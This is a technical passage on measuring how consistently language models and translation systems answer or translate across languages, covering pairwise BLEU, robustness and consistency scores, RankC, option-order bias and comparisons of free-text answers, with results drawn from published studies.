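Beam search normally gives the same output each time for the same input. Many chatbots choose words partly at random, so two translations of the same Italian sentence may differ. A tester who uses random sampling should translate each sentence several times to see how much the translations differ when the input language stays the same. The tester should also use the same settings to produce both files. Chatbots may add a remark such as "Here is the translation", which the tester should remove because the same remark in both files would raise the score.

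With k source languages, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of output files, so four languages give six pairs and twelve BLEU calculations. Averaging all the pairs treats the languages equally. A tester could instead compare every file only with the one translated from English, but this would miss disagreements among the other languages.

BLEU can also use several references at once, so a tester could compare each file with all the others together. This would raise the score, because an n-gram has to match only one of the references. In an example from Post, one system's translation into Finnish scored 22.04 against one human reference and 25.25 against two. Scores from this method therefore can't be compared with averages of pairwise scores.

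An average over many pairs can also hide a large gap. Translations from Spanish and Italian might agree closely with each other while both differ from the translation from Chinese. Reporting the score for each pair would show this gap.

### What to report

Gu and Feng's published code, *zero mnmt*, includes commands for translating the test sets, joining word fragments back into ordinary text and scoring the result against a human reference with SacreBLEU. To get pairwise BLEU, a tester can check that the lines in two of the model's output files correspond, use one file in place of the reference, then swap the files and score again.

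SacreBLEU prints a signature that lists its settings. The signature in Gu and Feng's paper shows that they distinguished capital from small letters, used one reference and exponential smoothing, and ran version 1.5.1. For most languages, they used the 13a tokeniser, which separates punctuation from words. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, explains that SacreBLEU scores are comparable if their signatures are identical, but finds that papers often omit them.

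The signature covers only the processing done inside SacreBLEU. The same review shows that standardising punctuation and splitting the text into tokens beforehand can raise BLEU by several points, so a tester has to describe any earlier processing separately.

A margin of error is also useful. Papineni and colleagues divided a test set of 500 sentences into 20 blocks and scored each block separately. The standard deviation between blocks was 1.7 to 3.9 points out of 100, depending on the system. Dividing by the square root of 20 suggests a standard error of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points for the whole set. Comparing two models block by block can measure the difference between them more precisely, because a difficult block tends to lower both scores.

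Another person should be able to repeat the test from a report that includes:

- the test set, the languages, the number of sentences and the method for matching them
- the exact model version, the prompt or language marker, and the decoding settings
- every change to the outputs before scoring, and how you treated empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language
- the full SacreBLEU signature for each output language
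- whether you scored whole files or single sentences
- both directional scores for every pair, the length of each file, and the method for averaging
- ordinary BLEU against human references for the same sentences, if references exist
- a margin of error, and how you calculated it
- the output files themselves, so that others can compute the score with different settings

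## Reading a pairwise BLEU score

Two translations can get a low pairwise BLEU score because one is wrong, because one is in the wrong language, or because both are good but use different words. A tester can't tell which from the score alone. A high score is ambiguous too, since both translations may contain the same mistake.

### Wording and meaning

BLEU compares wording, which is why the two invented translations with the same meaning scored 27.5 while the two that differed on who received the book scored 64.3. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tests how often real sentences cause this problem. It mainly covers sign language translation but also includes tests on ordinary written text.

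One test of BLEU used PAWS-X, a dataset of sentence pairs in seven languages. The sentences in each pair share most of their words. Some pairs mean the same thing, while in others a small change alters the meaning. Given one random pair of each kind, BLEU scores the paraphrase pair higher only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

PAWS-X was designed to be hard for measures of shared words, but BLEU also did poorly on pairs of subtitles that people had rated for similarity. The average BLEU score rose only from 9 in the lowest of four similarity bands to 14 in the highest.

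Good paraphrases can also get very different scores. In groups of sentences that expressed the same content in different words, BLEU fluctuated by 7.7 points within a group. The average gap between these scores and the scores for unrelated sentences was only 16.5 points. A difference of several points between two individual sentence pairs may therefore be due only to wording. Scoring a whole file removes much of this noise, but a model that often varies its wording will still score lower than one that doesn't.

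### Consistency and robustness

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, used almost the same score to study robustness. They had a model translate a test set twice, once as written and once with small changes such as misspellings. If y′ is the first output, y′_δ the second and y the human reference, their two measures are

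ROBUST = BLEU(y′_δ, y) / BLEU(y′, y)

CONSIS = harmonic mean of BLEU(y′_δ, y′) and BLEU(y′, y′_δ)

ROBUST is the share of translation quality that a model keeps when its input changes. CONSIS is pairwise BLEU with a different average, and it needs no reference translation. In an example from the paper, one model's BLEU falls from 40 to 38 and another's stays at 37. The first model has a ROBUST of 0.95 and the second has 1, although the first still translates the changed text better.

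Niu and colleagues describe consistency as sufficient but not necessary for robustness. It isn't necessary because a sentence can have several good translations. For example, Bremerman and colleagues gave a model 92 Japanese versions of "It is a kind of tomato". The correct outputs included "It is a variety of tomato" and "This is a type of tomato", and the difference between them lowers a consistency score. However, the model was not robust, because 52 of the 92 outputs were wrong, including "Something about tomatoes".

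Identical outputs get the same BLEU score against the reference, so ROBUST is 1 even if both translations are bad. To conclude that a model translates the changed input well, a tester also has to know that the original translation was good and that the two outputs mean nearly the same thing. A high pairwise BLEU score doesn't guarantee that their meanings match.

In experiments by Niu and colleagues, consistency (CONSIS) correlated closely with robustness (ROBUST), at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, French, Finnish and Japanese, then misspelled about one word in ten or changed the capital letters in about half the sentences. For English to German, misspellings cut the standard model's BLEU from 39.70 to 29.38, a ROBUST of 74.0%, and its CONSIS was 60.6. A model trained on words split into pieces in varying ways did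 better on both, with a ROBUST of 83.6% and a CONSIS of 70.7.

The relationship was weaker across language pairs. With misspelled input, the standard Finnish–English model kept 87.5% of its BLEU and had a consistency of 70.1, while the French–English model kept 83.1% but had a higher consistency of 73.1. The experiment covered only misspellings and capital letters, not paraphrases or translations of the input.

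Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, found a weaker link between consistency and quality even within language pairs. They trained models partly on translations produced by an earlier model, which raised consistency on misspelled input in all five directions tested, from 73.1 to 76.5 for English to German. But misspellings also reduced the new English–German model's translation quality more, by 0.802 points, up from 0.684, on BLEURT, a learned quality measure. The loss grew in four of the five directions, although in two of them the change was within the margin of error.

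They also tested the method of varying how words are split. On average, in translation from English into German, Russian and Japanese, it was about as consistent as the models trained on earlier translations (71.9 compared with 70.4) but lost much less quality (0.547 compared with 0.868). A tester who looked only at consistency would have missed most of this difference. One possible reason for the closer link in the earlier study is that both of its measures used BLEU.

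Wording can also change a lot without a clear change in quality. Hsu and colleagues trained the same English–German model twice, changing only the random starting values, and just 14.2% of the translations were identical. Two professional annotators agreed that one version was worse for about 36% of the sentences. About half of the sentences therefore had different translations but no agreed difference in quality.

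When references exist, a tester can measure robustness directly. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, used COMET, a learned measure that compares a translation with its source and a reference. They estimated how many COMET points a model would lose if every word in the input had two letters swapped. For English to French, an older model trained only on that pair would lose 71 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 4.5, although they scored about one point apart on clean text.

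### Translation quality and off-target outputs

Pairwise BLEU tends to rise with translation quality, because two translations that are both close to the same human version are usually close to each other. *Target Conditioning for One-to-Many Generation* (Lachaux, Joulin and Lample, 2020) compares two ways of producing ten German translations of each English sentence. With beam search, the translations scored 66.3 against human references and 74.0 against each other. With random sampling, the scores were 28.2 and 11.8.

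Gu and Feng's three methods rank in the same order on pairwise BLEU, translation quality, and the share of outputs in the requested language. Outputs in any other language are called off-target. If a model translates an Italian sentence into German but leaves the Dutch version of that sentence in Dutch, the two outputs will share few words, and the Dutch output will also score badly against a German reference. Off-target outputs therefore usually lower both pairwise BLEU and BLEU against a reference.

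Translations into the wrong language can occasionally raise pairwise BLEU. A model trained only on pairs that include English, like Gu and Feng's, might translate both the Italian and the Dutch sentence into English. The two outputs could then match perfectly, even though both are useless to someone who asked for German.

Off-target outputs probably explain little of the gain on the TED talks. They fell by about 0.8 percentage points, from 6.8% for the baseline to 6.0% for Gu and Feng's method. Even if each of the baseline's extra off-target outputs were in a different sentence pair, they would affect only about 1.7% of the pairs. That would account for roughly 0.4 points of pairwise BLEU, while the gain for translation into Italian was 2.54 points. Better translation in general could still explain much of the remaining gain, so the experiment doesn't separate consistency from quality.

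The problem can be much larger with less similar languages. On another dataset, which included Arabic, Chinese and Russian, 25.9% of the baseline's outputs were off-target, compared with 13.3% for the new method. A rise in pairwise BLEU there could come largely from the model learning to use the right language. A tester should run a language identifier on every output file, report the share of off-target outputs, and calculate the score with and without the affected pairs. Language identifiers make mistakes, especially on short sentences, so it helps to check some flagged outputs by hand.

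### How human translators score

The highest possible pairwise BLEU is 100, but good translations can score far below it. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) wanted a model to offer several different translations of a sentence, so they treated a low score as a sign of variety rather than inconsistency. For comparison, they measured how much human translators agreed with each other.

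| Translations compared | English to German | English to French | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| By different people | 35.5 | 46.5 | 25.3 |
| By one model, using beam search | 73.0 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| By one model, using random sampling | 24.1 | 32.0 | 48.2 |

The human figures come from ten translations of each English sentence and three of each Chinese one. For English to German, the human and beam-search translations were about equally close to the human references (69.6 and 69.9), but pairwise BLEU was about twice as high for beam search. Random sampling had a lower pairwise BLEU than the human translations, but it scored only 37.8 against the references. A low pairwise BLEU can therefore mean that the translations are good but varied, or that they are bad.

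Neither the human figure nor the beam-search figures are targets for a consistency test. The human figure compares different people's translations of the same sentence, while a consistency test compares one model's translations of different inputs. A single model tends to word things in similar ways, so its translations should normally be more alike than those of ten people. The beam-search figures compare the best candidates from a single search, which often differ only in their last few words.

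Another useful comparison is between the outputs of two trained copies of one model on identical inputs. The two English–German models that Hsu and colleagues trained had a pairwise BLEU of about 72, and two English–Japanese models had about 54, so a score can be far from 100 even when the input doesn't change.

How much good translations vary also depends on the text. *PaliBench* (Metzger and Phophichit, 2026) built a test from three published English translations of Buddhist scriptures because faithful versions can differ in terminology, register and interpretation. Translations of scientific texts vary too. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that four translation systems varied their English–French terminology less than human translators did. Making the systems follow a glossary improved accuracy and consistency but also suppressed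 valid variation. Pushing a model towards perfect agreement can therefore make its translations less faithful.

### CONSIST and the Duolingo experiments

Bremerman and colleagues needed a score for hundreds of synonymous inputs at once. Their measure, CONSIST, puts identical outputs into groups and orders the groups from largest to smallest. If there are n inputs and Gⱼ is the number of outputs in the jth group, then

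CONSIST = (1/n) × (G₁/1 + G₂/2 + G₃/3 + …)

The largest group counts in full, the next counts half, the one after that a third, and so on. Suppose 1,000 inputs produce one translation 750 times, another 200 times and another 50 times. The score is (750 + 100 + 16.7)/1,000, or about 0.867. The published results are this score multiplied by 100.

CONSIST is quick to calculate, but it treats a changed comma like a completely different translation. Bremerman and colleagues warn that it may not work well for long sentences, where outputs rarely match exactly.

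The lowest possible score also depends on the number of inputs. Two inputs with different outputs score (1 + ½)/2, or 0.75. Ten inputs with ten different outputs score 0.29, and a thousand with a thousand different outputs score less than 0.01. This makes it risky to compare scores across languages in the Duolingo data, because the test set has about six times as many versions of each sentence in Japanese as in Vietnamese.

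Bremerman and colleagues tested whether further training on different wordings makes a model more consistent. They further trained the multilingual model M2M-100 on Duolingo sentences in Hungarian, Japanese or Portuguese, each paired with its English translation. They used the most common wording of each sentence, ten random wordings, or all available wordings. They then tested translation into English, including from Korean and Vietnamese, which the further training had left out. Each cell below gives BLEU against the English reference, followed by CONSIST.

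| Input language | No further training | Most common wording | Ten random wordings | All wordings | Ten random wordings, all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 49.3 / 55.8 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 65.9 / 75.7 | 65.5 / 78.8 | 68.8 / 77.1 |
| Japanese | 44.6 / 52.4 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 65.2 / 73.8 | 55.3 / 75.2 | 67.6 / 76.0 |
| Portuguese | 49.5 / 54.7 | 51.2 / 47.3 | 67.3 / 72.3 | 66.7 / 77.6 | 68.5 / 73.4 |
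| Korean | 45.5 / 58.5 | 59.4 / 66.1 | 64.0 / 73.2 | 59.0 / 74.8 | 68.5 / 73.9 |
| Vietnamese | 56.6 / 69.3 | 64.5 / 71.8 | 68.1 / 77.6 | 66.0 / 78.8 | 69.1 / 78.8 |

Quality and consistency often rose together, but not always. Training on the most common wording raised both BLEU and CONSIST in four of the five languages. In Portuguese, it raised BLEU from 49.5 to 51.2 but lowered CONSIST from 54.7 to 47.3.

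Training on all the wordings instead of ten raised consistency and lowered BLEU in every language. The largest drop was in Japanese, where BLEU fell from 65.2 to 55.3. A smaller Japanese–English model showed the same pattern. Its average number of different translations per sentence fell from 15.2 to 9.1, but the share that matched the reference exactly also fell, from 33.0% to 22.6%. A tester who looked only at consistency would have chosen the model with the worse translations.

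Part of the improvement in BLEU probably came from training on Duolingo's short sentences, since the test data also came from Duolingo. The retrained models generally did slightly worse than the original on other collections of sentences, and they did worse on noisy Japanese text from the internet. Artificial changes, such as random misspellings in Hungarian and Portuguese, helped much less than real variations in wording. Still, the gains in Korean and Vietnamese suggest that some of what the model learned carried over to other languages.

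As a check on CONSIST, Bremerman and colleagues also calculated pairwise BLEU for the four Portuguese models. The original model scored 58.3. The score was 53 after training on the most common wording, 73.2 after training on ten random wordings and 78.3 after training on all the wordings. Both metrics rank the models in the same order.

The printed formula for pairwise BLEU doesn't match its description in the text. The text describes an average over all pairs of outputs, but the formula adds up scores only for pairs of distinct outputs and still divides by the number of all pairs. A model that gave the same translation every time would have no such pairs and would score zero. The reported scores rise as the outputs become more alike, so they fit the description, not the formula.

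In the earlier example, the thousand outputs fall into groups of 750, 200 and 50 identical outputs. They make 499,500 pairs, of which 302,000 are identical. If every other pair had a BLEU of 50, the average over all pairs would be 80.2. The printed formula would give 0.0003, because it adds only three scores of 50 before dividing by 499,500. Anyone reusing the measure should average over all pairs. The quickest way is to score each pair of distinct outputs once, multiply that score by the number of times the pair occurs, and count identical pairs as 100.

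### Alternatives to BLEU

*NMTScore* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) compares several ways of deciding whether two sentences in the same language mean the same thing. The table shows how often each was right on English sentence pairs from the news and on PAWS-X in five languages.

| Measure | What it compares | News pairs | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | Sequences of words | 64.2% | 59.4% |
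| chrF | Sequences of characters | 69.9% | 57.9% |
| Sentence-BERT | One vector for each whole sentence | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| BERTScore | Vectors for the parts of each sentence | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| NMTScore (three versions) | Probabilities from a translation model | 71.7–72.6% | 71.7–74.0% |

chrF gives partial credit for related forms such as "returned" and "returning", which BLEU treats as entirely different words. This is useful in languages where words have many endings. But it still measures surface form, so it gives little credit for a synonym with different letters and too much for a different word with similar ones.

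Sentence-BERT and BERTScore compare texts using vectors, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. They can recognise synonyms, but they did no better than BLEU on PAWS-X. Sentence-BERT gave "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" a similarity of 1.00, but gave the first sentence and its paraphrase "Flights to Florida from New York" 0.99. Replacing BLEU with such a measure would penalise harmless rewording less but could still miss serious errors.

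NMTScore handled this example correctly. One version translates sentence B into another language and calculates the probability of that translation given sentence A. It divides this by the probability of the same translation given B, then repeats the procedure with the sentences swapped and averages the two results. But NMTScore was less good at recognising sentences with similar meanings and very different phrasing. It also adds a second translation model, whose errors may resemble those of the model under test.

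Ranum and colleagues instead have a language model write multiple-choice questions about the content of a reference translation, such as who did something or when. The model then answers them using only the translation under test, and the score is the share of correct answers. On PAWS-X, this measure ranked a true paraphrase above a pair with a changed meaning 83% of the time, compared with 61% for BLEU. It was also six to seven times less sensitive to paraphrasing. But English pairs with a changed meaning still scored 55.7% on average, because most of the questions concerned details that hadn't changed.

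For a consistency test, the tester could write questions from one output, answer them from the other, and then swap the two. This would take more computing time than in the original setting, where writing and checking the questions took 22 to 24 minutes per test set on one graphics card, and scoring another system took only two or three. A pairwise test would need new questions for every output file. Errors in an output could also produce misleading questions, since the method relies on the reference being correct.

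COMET has a similar difficulty. It takes a source sentence as well as a reference, and a cross-lingual test has two sources. The tester would have to choose one source or run the calculation with both, and either way would be using an output that may be wrong as the reference.

The choice of measure can change which system looks most consistent, as Dahan and colleagues found for terminology. A practical approach is to report pairwise BLEU with a measure of meaning, and to read the sentence pairs on which the two disagree most. Pairs with high BLEU and a low meaning score are likely to include changed names, numbers and negations. Those with low BLEU and a high meaning score should mostly be harmless differences in wording.

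## Comparing answers chosen from a fixed list

If a model chooses from a list of options, the tester can give each option a code that stays the same in every language, so that "Germany" and "Alemania" might both be option 3. Two answers agree if they have the same code.

A chatbot can answer by writing the letter or text of an option. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can instead calculate the probability of each option and take the most probable one. This also ranks all the options, which some measures need.

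### Three ways to count agreement

The invented table below shows a model's answers to five questions in four languages.

| Question | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Matching pairs | Unanimous? | Share giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | 6 of 6 | Yes | 4/4 |
| 2 | A | A | A | C | 3 of 6 | No | 3/4 |
| 3 | D | D | A | A | 2 of 6 | No | 2/4 |
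| 4 | C | A | B | C | 1 of 6 | No | 2/4 |
| 5 | A | B | C | D | 0 of 6 | No | 1/4 |

- Average pairwise agreement is the share of language pairs with the same answer. Here 12 of the 30 pairs match, so it is 40%.
- Unanimous agreement is the share of questions with the same answer in every language. Only question 1 qualifies, so it is 20%.
- Commonest-answer agreement is the average share of languages that give the most frequent answer. Here it is 60%.

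The same outputs therefore score 20%, 40% or 60%, and a result means little unless the tester says which measure it uses.

For a single question, if n_c of the k languages choose option c, pairwise agreement is

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (k(k − 1))

with the sum taken over the options. For question 3 this is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(4 × 3), or one third. Commonest-answer agreement ignores how the remaining languages split, so it gives questions 3 and 4 the same score. It also has a high minimum when there are few options. On a yes-or-no question, at least half the languages must give the commonest answer.

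Unanimous agreement can only fall or stay the same as languages are added. In the table, English and Spanish agree on 60% of the questions. Adding Hindi lowers agreement to 40%, and adding Japanese lowers it to 20%. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time in each language, and its deviations are independent across languages and never match each other. Its answers would be unanimous on about 81% of questions in four languages but only 4% in 61. Real deviations tend to cluster on hard questions, so agreement usually falls more slowly, but the drop can still be steep. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT chose the same answer in six languages only about 26% of the time.

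In the Swiss voting figures given earlier, answers count as consistent only if they are the same in all four languages. This is stricter than comparing two languages, although having only two possible answers makes agreement easier.

### Exam questions in Persian and English

Harder questions can produce much more disagreement, even from strong models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 four-option engineering questions in Persian and English. GPT-5 chose the same option in both languages on 83.4% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 82.7%, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 74.8% each.

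Comparing accuracy scores misses most of this disagreement, because accuracy differed between the languages by at most 2.5 points. GPT-5, for example, answered 34 questions correctly only in English and 28 only in Persian, so its accuracy was nearly the same in both. It was wrong in both languages on 56 questions, and the published figures imply that it chose the same wrong option on about 46 of them.

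Translation errors probably explain little of the disagreement, because only five questions became easier or harder in the same language for at least three of the four models. However, each model answered each version only once, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again in the same language. The researchers used the models through the website Perplexity, which may have let the models search the web. The tests took place in October 2025, and newer models may do better.

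### RankC

The measures so far use only the model's first choice. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC, which compares the full rankings. For a question with M candidate answers, it works as follows:

1. Rank the candidates by probability in each language.
2. For each j from 1 to M, count the candidates that are in the top j in both languages, and divide by j. Call this overlap P@j.
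3. Give each overlap the weight wⱼ = e^(M − j) / (e^(M − 1) + e^(M − 2) + … + e^0), so that the top of the ranking counts most and the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up wⱼ × P@j to get the score for the question, then average over all questions.

The table compares the ranking A, B, C in one language with two possible rankings in another.

| j | Weight | Overlap with A, C, B | Overlap with B, A, C |
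|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| RankC | | 0.878 | 0.335 |

Both alternatives swap two neighbouring candidates, but swapping the top two lowers the score far more. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It treats all positions equally, so it would be 0.5 in both cases.

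RankC can never be zero, because the last overlap compares the complete lists and is always 1. With three candidates, even a fully reversed ranking scores 0.212, though the minimum is close to zero with ten. Two random rankings also score higher on shorter lists, averaging about 0.38 with four candidates and 0.16 with ten, so RankC scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

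The weights also make RankC depend almost entirely on the top few ranks. With ten candidates, the first three overlaps carry 95% of the weight. A question scores at least 79% if the top answers match and at most 37% if they differ. Qi and colleagues suggest calling two languages highly consistent if they score about 63% or more, because matching top answers add that much through the first overlap alone. But a shared top answer also counts in every later overlap, which raises the minimum score to 79% when the top answers always match.

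### Early results with RankC

Qi and colleagues tested models on BMLAMA, a set of factual statements, each with a missing word or name and about ten candidates to fill the gap. The main version has 6,792 statements in each of 17 languages. Average RankC was only 25% for the 3-billion-parameter model BLOOM-3b, and about 32% for both XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large.

Larger models in the BLOOM series were more accurate but hardly more consistent. Average accuracy rose from 21.1% in the version with 560 million parameters to 26.0% in the version with 3 billion, while RankC rose from 23.1% to 25.2%. These models are tiny by current standards, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, where consistency improved little compared with accuracy.

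Answers were much more consistent for some language pairs than others. They agreed relatively well among English, French, Spanish and Catalan, and between Russian and Ukrainian. Across 53 languages, RankC was strongly correlated with the share of word pieces that two languages had in common (0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model), and less strongly with how closely the languages are related (0.28 to 0.40). Answers could differ even between closely related languages. For example, BLOOM-3b correctly chose London as the place where David Cameron worked when the statement was in Russian, but chose Moscow when it was in Ukrainian.

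Newer models have scored higher, but on a different test. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used MMMLU, a human translation of the general-knowledge test MMLU with four options per question. Qwen3-14B scored 76.1% for consistency, Gemma3-12B 73.6%, Aya-Expanse-8B 72.2%, Qwen2.5-14B 68.6% and Llama3.1-8B 60.9%. Much of the difference from the BLOOM results may come from the test, since Qwen2.5-7B had a RankC of 39.0% on BMLAMA and 66.4% on MMMLU in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

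### MuBench

In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test by using GPT-4o to translate twelve English test sets into 60 other languages. They measured consistency as the share of questions on which the top answers in two languages match exactly. They rejected RankC because, when a question has one answer, the order of the other options is often irrelevant and could distort the score. However, their measure can't distinguish a near tie between two options from a complete change in the ranking. RankC can, but gives only a little credit when the top two options trade places.

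The table shows some of their results. BMLAMA is the set of factual statements described above. MultiNLI is an implication task like the one Ohmer and colleagues used, with three possible answers. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult academic questions, usually with ten options.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Agreement, all language pairs | Agreement with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMLAMA | GPT-4o | 66.9% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
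| BMLAMA | Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| MultiNLI | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 74.6% | 79.3% |
| MultiNLI | Gemma 2 27B | 75.4% | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| MultiNLI | Gemma 3 1B | 32.7% | 86.2% | 92.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 19.2% | 53.2% | 54.9% |

Agreement with English is usually higher than agreement over all pairs. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that English is central to carrying knowledge between languages. A simpler explanation is that models are usually most accurate in English, which would raise agreement with it. Either way, only 60 of the 1,830 language pairs include English, so a tester who compares each language only with English will usually overestimate agreement among the others.

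Models can also rank differently on accuracy and consistency. On MultiNLI, Gemma 3 1B was no more accurate than random guessing among three answers, yet it was the most consistent model tested, probably because it gave the same answer to most questions in every language.

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o was twice as accurate as Gemma 3 27B but less consistent. This comparison is less reliable because GPT-4o wrote out its answers, while the researchers scored Gemma by the probability it assigned to each option as a continuation of the question. An option with common wording may be probable in many languages regardless of the question, which would raise consistency without reflecting any knowledge of the subject.

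The results complicate the earlier finding about model size, because they show that larger models can be much more consistent, at least where they are also much more accurate. On BMLAMA, agreement over all pairs rose from 29.6% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 49.8% for the one with 14 billion, while accuracy rose from 27.2% to 51.7%. On MMLU, accuracy rose by less than six points, and agreement rose only from 49.2% to 52.6%.

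Han and colleagues also found that the options in the original 17-language BMLAMA did not always match across languages, so they retranslated the dataset from English. These mismatches could have lowered the 2023 RankC scores by an unknown amount.

### Option order and labels

Many models favour certain positions or letters. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed performance by 13% to 85%. Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mainly to a preference for particular option letters.

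A model's bias toward a particular option letter can raise or lower its consistency score. If a model always chooses A, its answers will match perfectly when the options are in the same order in every language. If the tester shuffles four options separately in each language and compares the content of the answers, the same model's answers in any two languages will match only about 25% of the time.

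*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measures position bias by moving the correct answer through every position. A tester can do this using the same answer order in every language, then repeat the test with orders that differ between languages. If agreement between languages is much higher when the orders match, position or letter explains part of that agreement.

A preference for one answer can have a similar effect even when the options have no letters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports that Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of 48 proposals in the Swiss test in German. A model that voted no 45 times in each of the four languages would give the same answer in all of them on at least 36 proposals (75%), even if no proposal got a yes in more than one language.

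Translation may also change the option labels. When a language model translated a 30-question physics test for *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), 20 of the Arabic questions had some non-Latin option letters. All 30 of the model's Arabic answers also used non-Latin letters. A script that looks only for the letters A to D would miss these answers.

Similar problems arise when the tester reads probabilities. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Jais, a model for Arabic and English, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. Counting Arabic letters as well as Latin ones changed the model's choice on 35.4% of the Arabic questions. The share of answers that were option C rose from 28.5% to 59.6%, but accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 30.8%.

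Replacing letters with symbols may not solve the problem. *ABCD* (2026) suggests that "X" may introduce its own bias, because people often use it to mark wrong answers. The tester should use the same labels in every language, and the scoring script should accept every form in which the model writes them.

### What multiple choice leaves out

A list of options lets the model recognise the right answer rather than produce it, and excludes most wrong answers. A model that would answer an open question differently in two languages may therefore give the same answer in both when it has only four options.

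*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) asked the same questions in eight languages, with and without answer options. For Gemma 2 27B, agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.581 with options to 0.237 without them. The correction can't explain the drop, because chance agreement was also lower without options. Some of the drop may come from failing to match short answers that mean the same thing, a problem that a fixed list avoids.

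Giving a model a list of answers can also help more in some languages than in others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots' accuracy on multiple-choice and free-response questions about the news. Multiple choice raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 in Arabic, the difference was 32 points. If the list helps more in one language than in another, a multiple-choice test can hide a gap that users would notice when they ask open questions.

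A list may also leave out answers that matter in ordinary use, such as "it depends", a request for more information, or a correct answer that the test's author overlooked. A tester can estimate how much the format affects the result by asking a random sample of the questions again without options.

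## Comparing free-text answers written in different languages

If a model names the capital of Greece as "Athens" in English and "Αθήνα" in Greek, its answers are consistent, but BLEU can't detect this because it counts shared words and the answers have none. To compare them, a tester can translate the answers into one language, convert them into vectors that work across languages, or ask another model to judge them. All three methods make errors, and tend to make more in languages with little training data. The models under test also tend to be less consistent in these languages, so a tester can easily confuse measurement errors with real inconsistency.

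### Translating before comparing

In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models the same questions in English and 30 other languages. They translated the non-English answers into English with NLLB, then used tools made for English to compare each translated answer with the model's own English answer.

Researchers wrote 150 factual questions to measure information consistency. For each question, a language model split the English answer and the translated answer into separate claims and checked whether the other answer supported them. Precision is the share of claims in the translated answer that the English answer supports. Recall is the share of claims in the English answer that the translated answer supports. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

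Suppose an English answer makes ten claims and the Hindi answer makes four, three of which match claims in the English one. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/10, and the F1 score is 0.43. Precision alone would not reflect how much the Hindi answer left out. In one real case, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English. Its Hindi answer was 85 words long after translation and contradicted the English one.

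For empathy consistency, the models replied to 100 messages from a dataset of online mental health support. Three classifiers checked whether a reply expressed emotions such as warmth, showed an understanding of the person's situation, and explored their feelings further. A pair of replies scored 1 if all three results matched and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Information, all languages | Information, Latin script | Information, Indic scripts | Empathy, all languages |
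|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

These models are now old, but the table shows that consistency in one respect doesn't guarantee consistency in another. Aya Expanse 8B was far less consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash on information but slightly more consistent on empathy.

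To estimate the method's own error, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared them with the originals. A perfect method would score 1, and the scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. The main test translates each answer only once, so its error may be smaller. Still, a difference of a few hundredths between two languages could come from translation error. Aya's drop from 0.59 to 0.11 is much too large to be explained that way, since Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil all scored at least 0.86 in this check.

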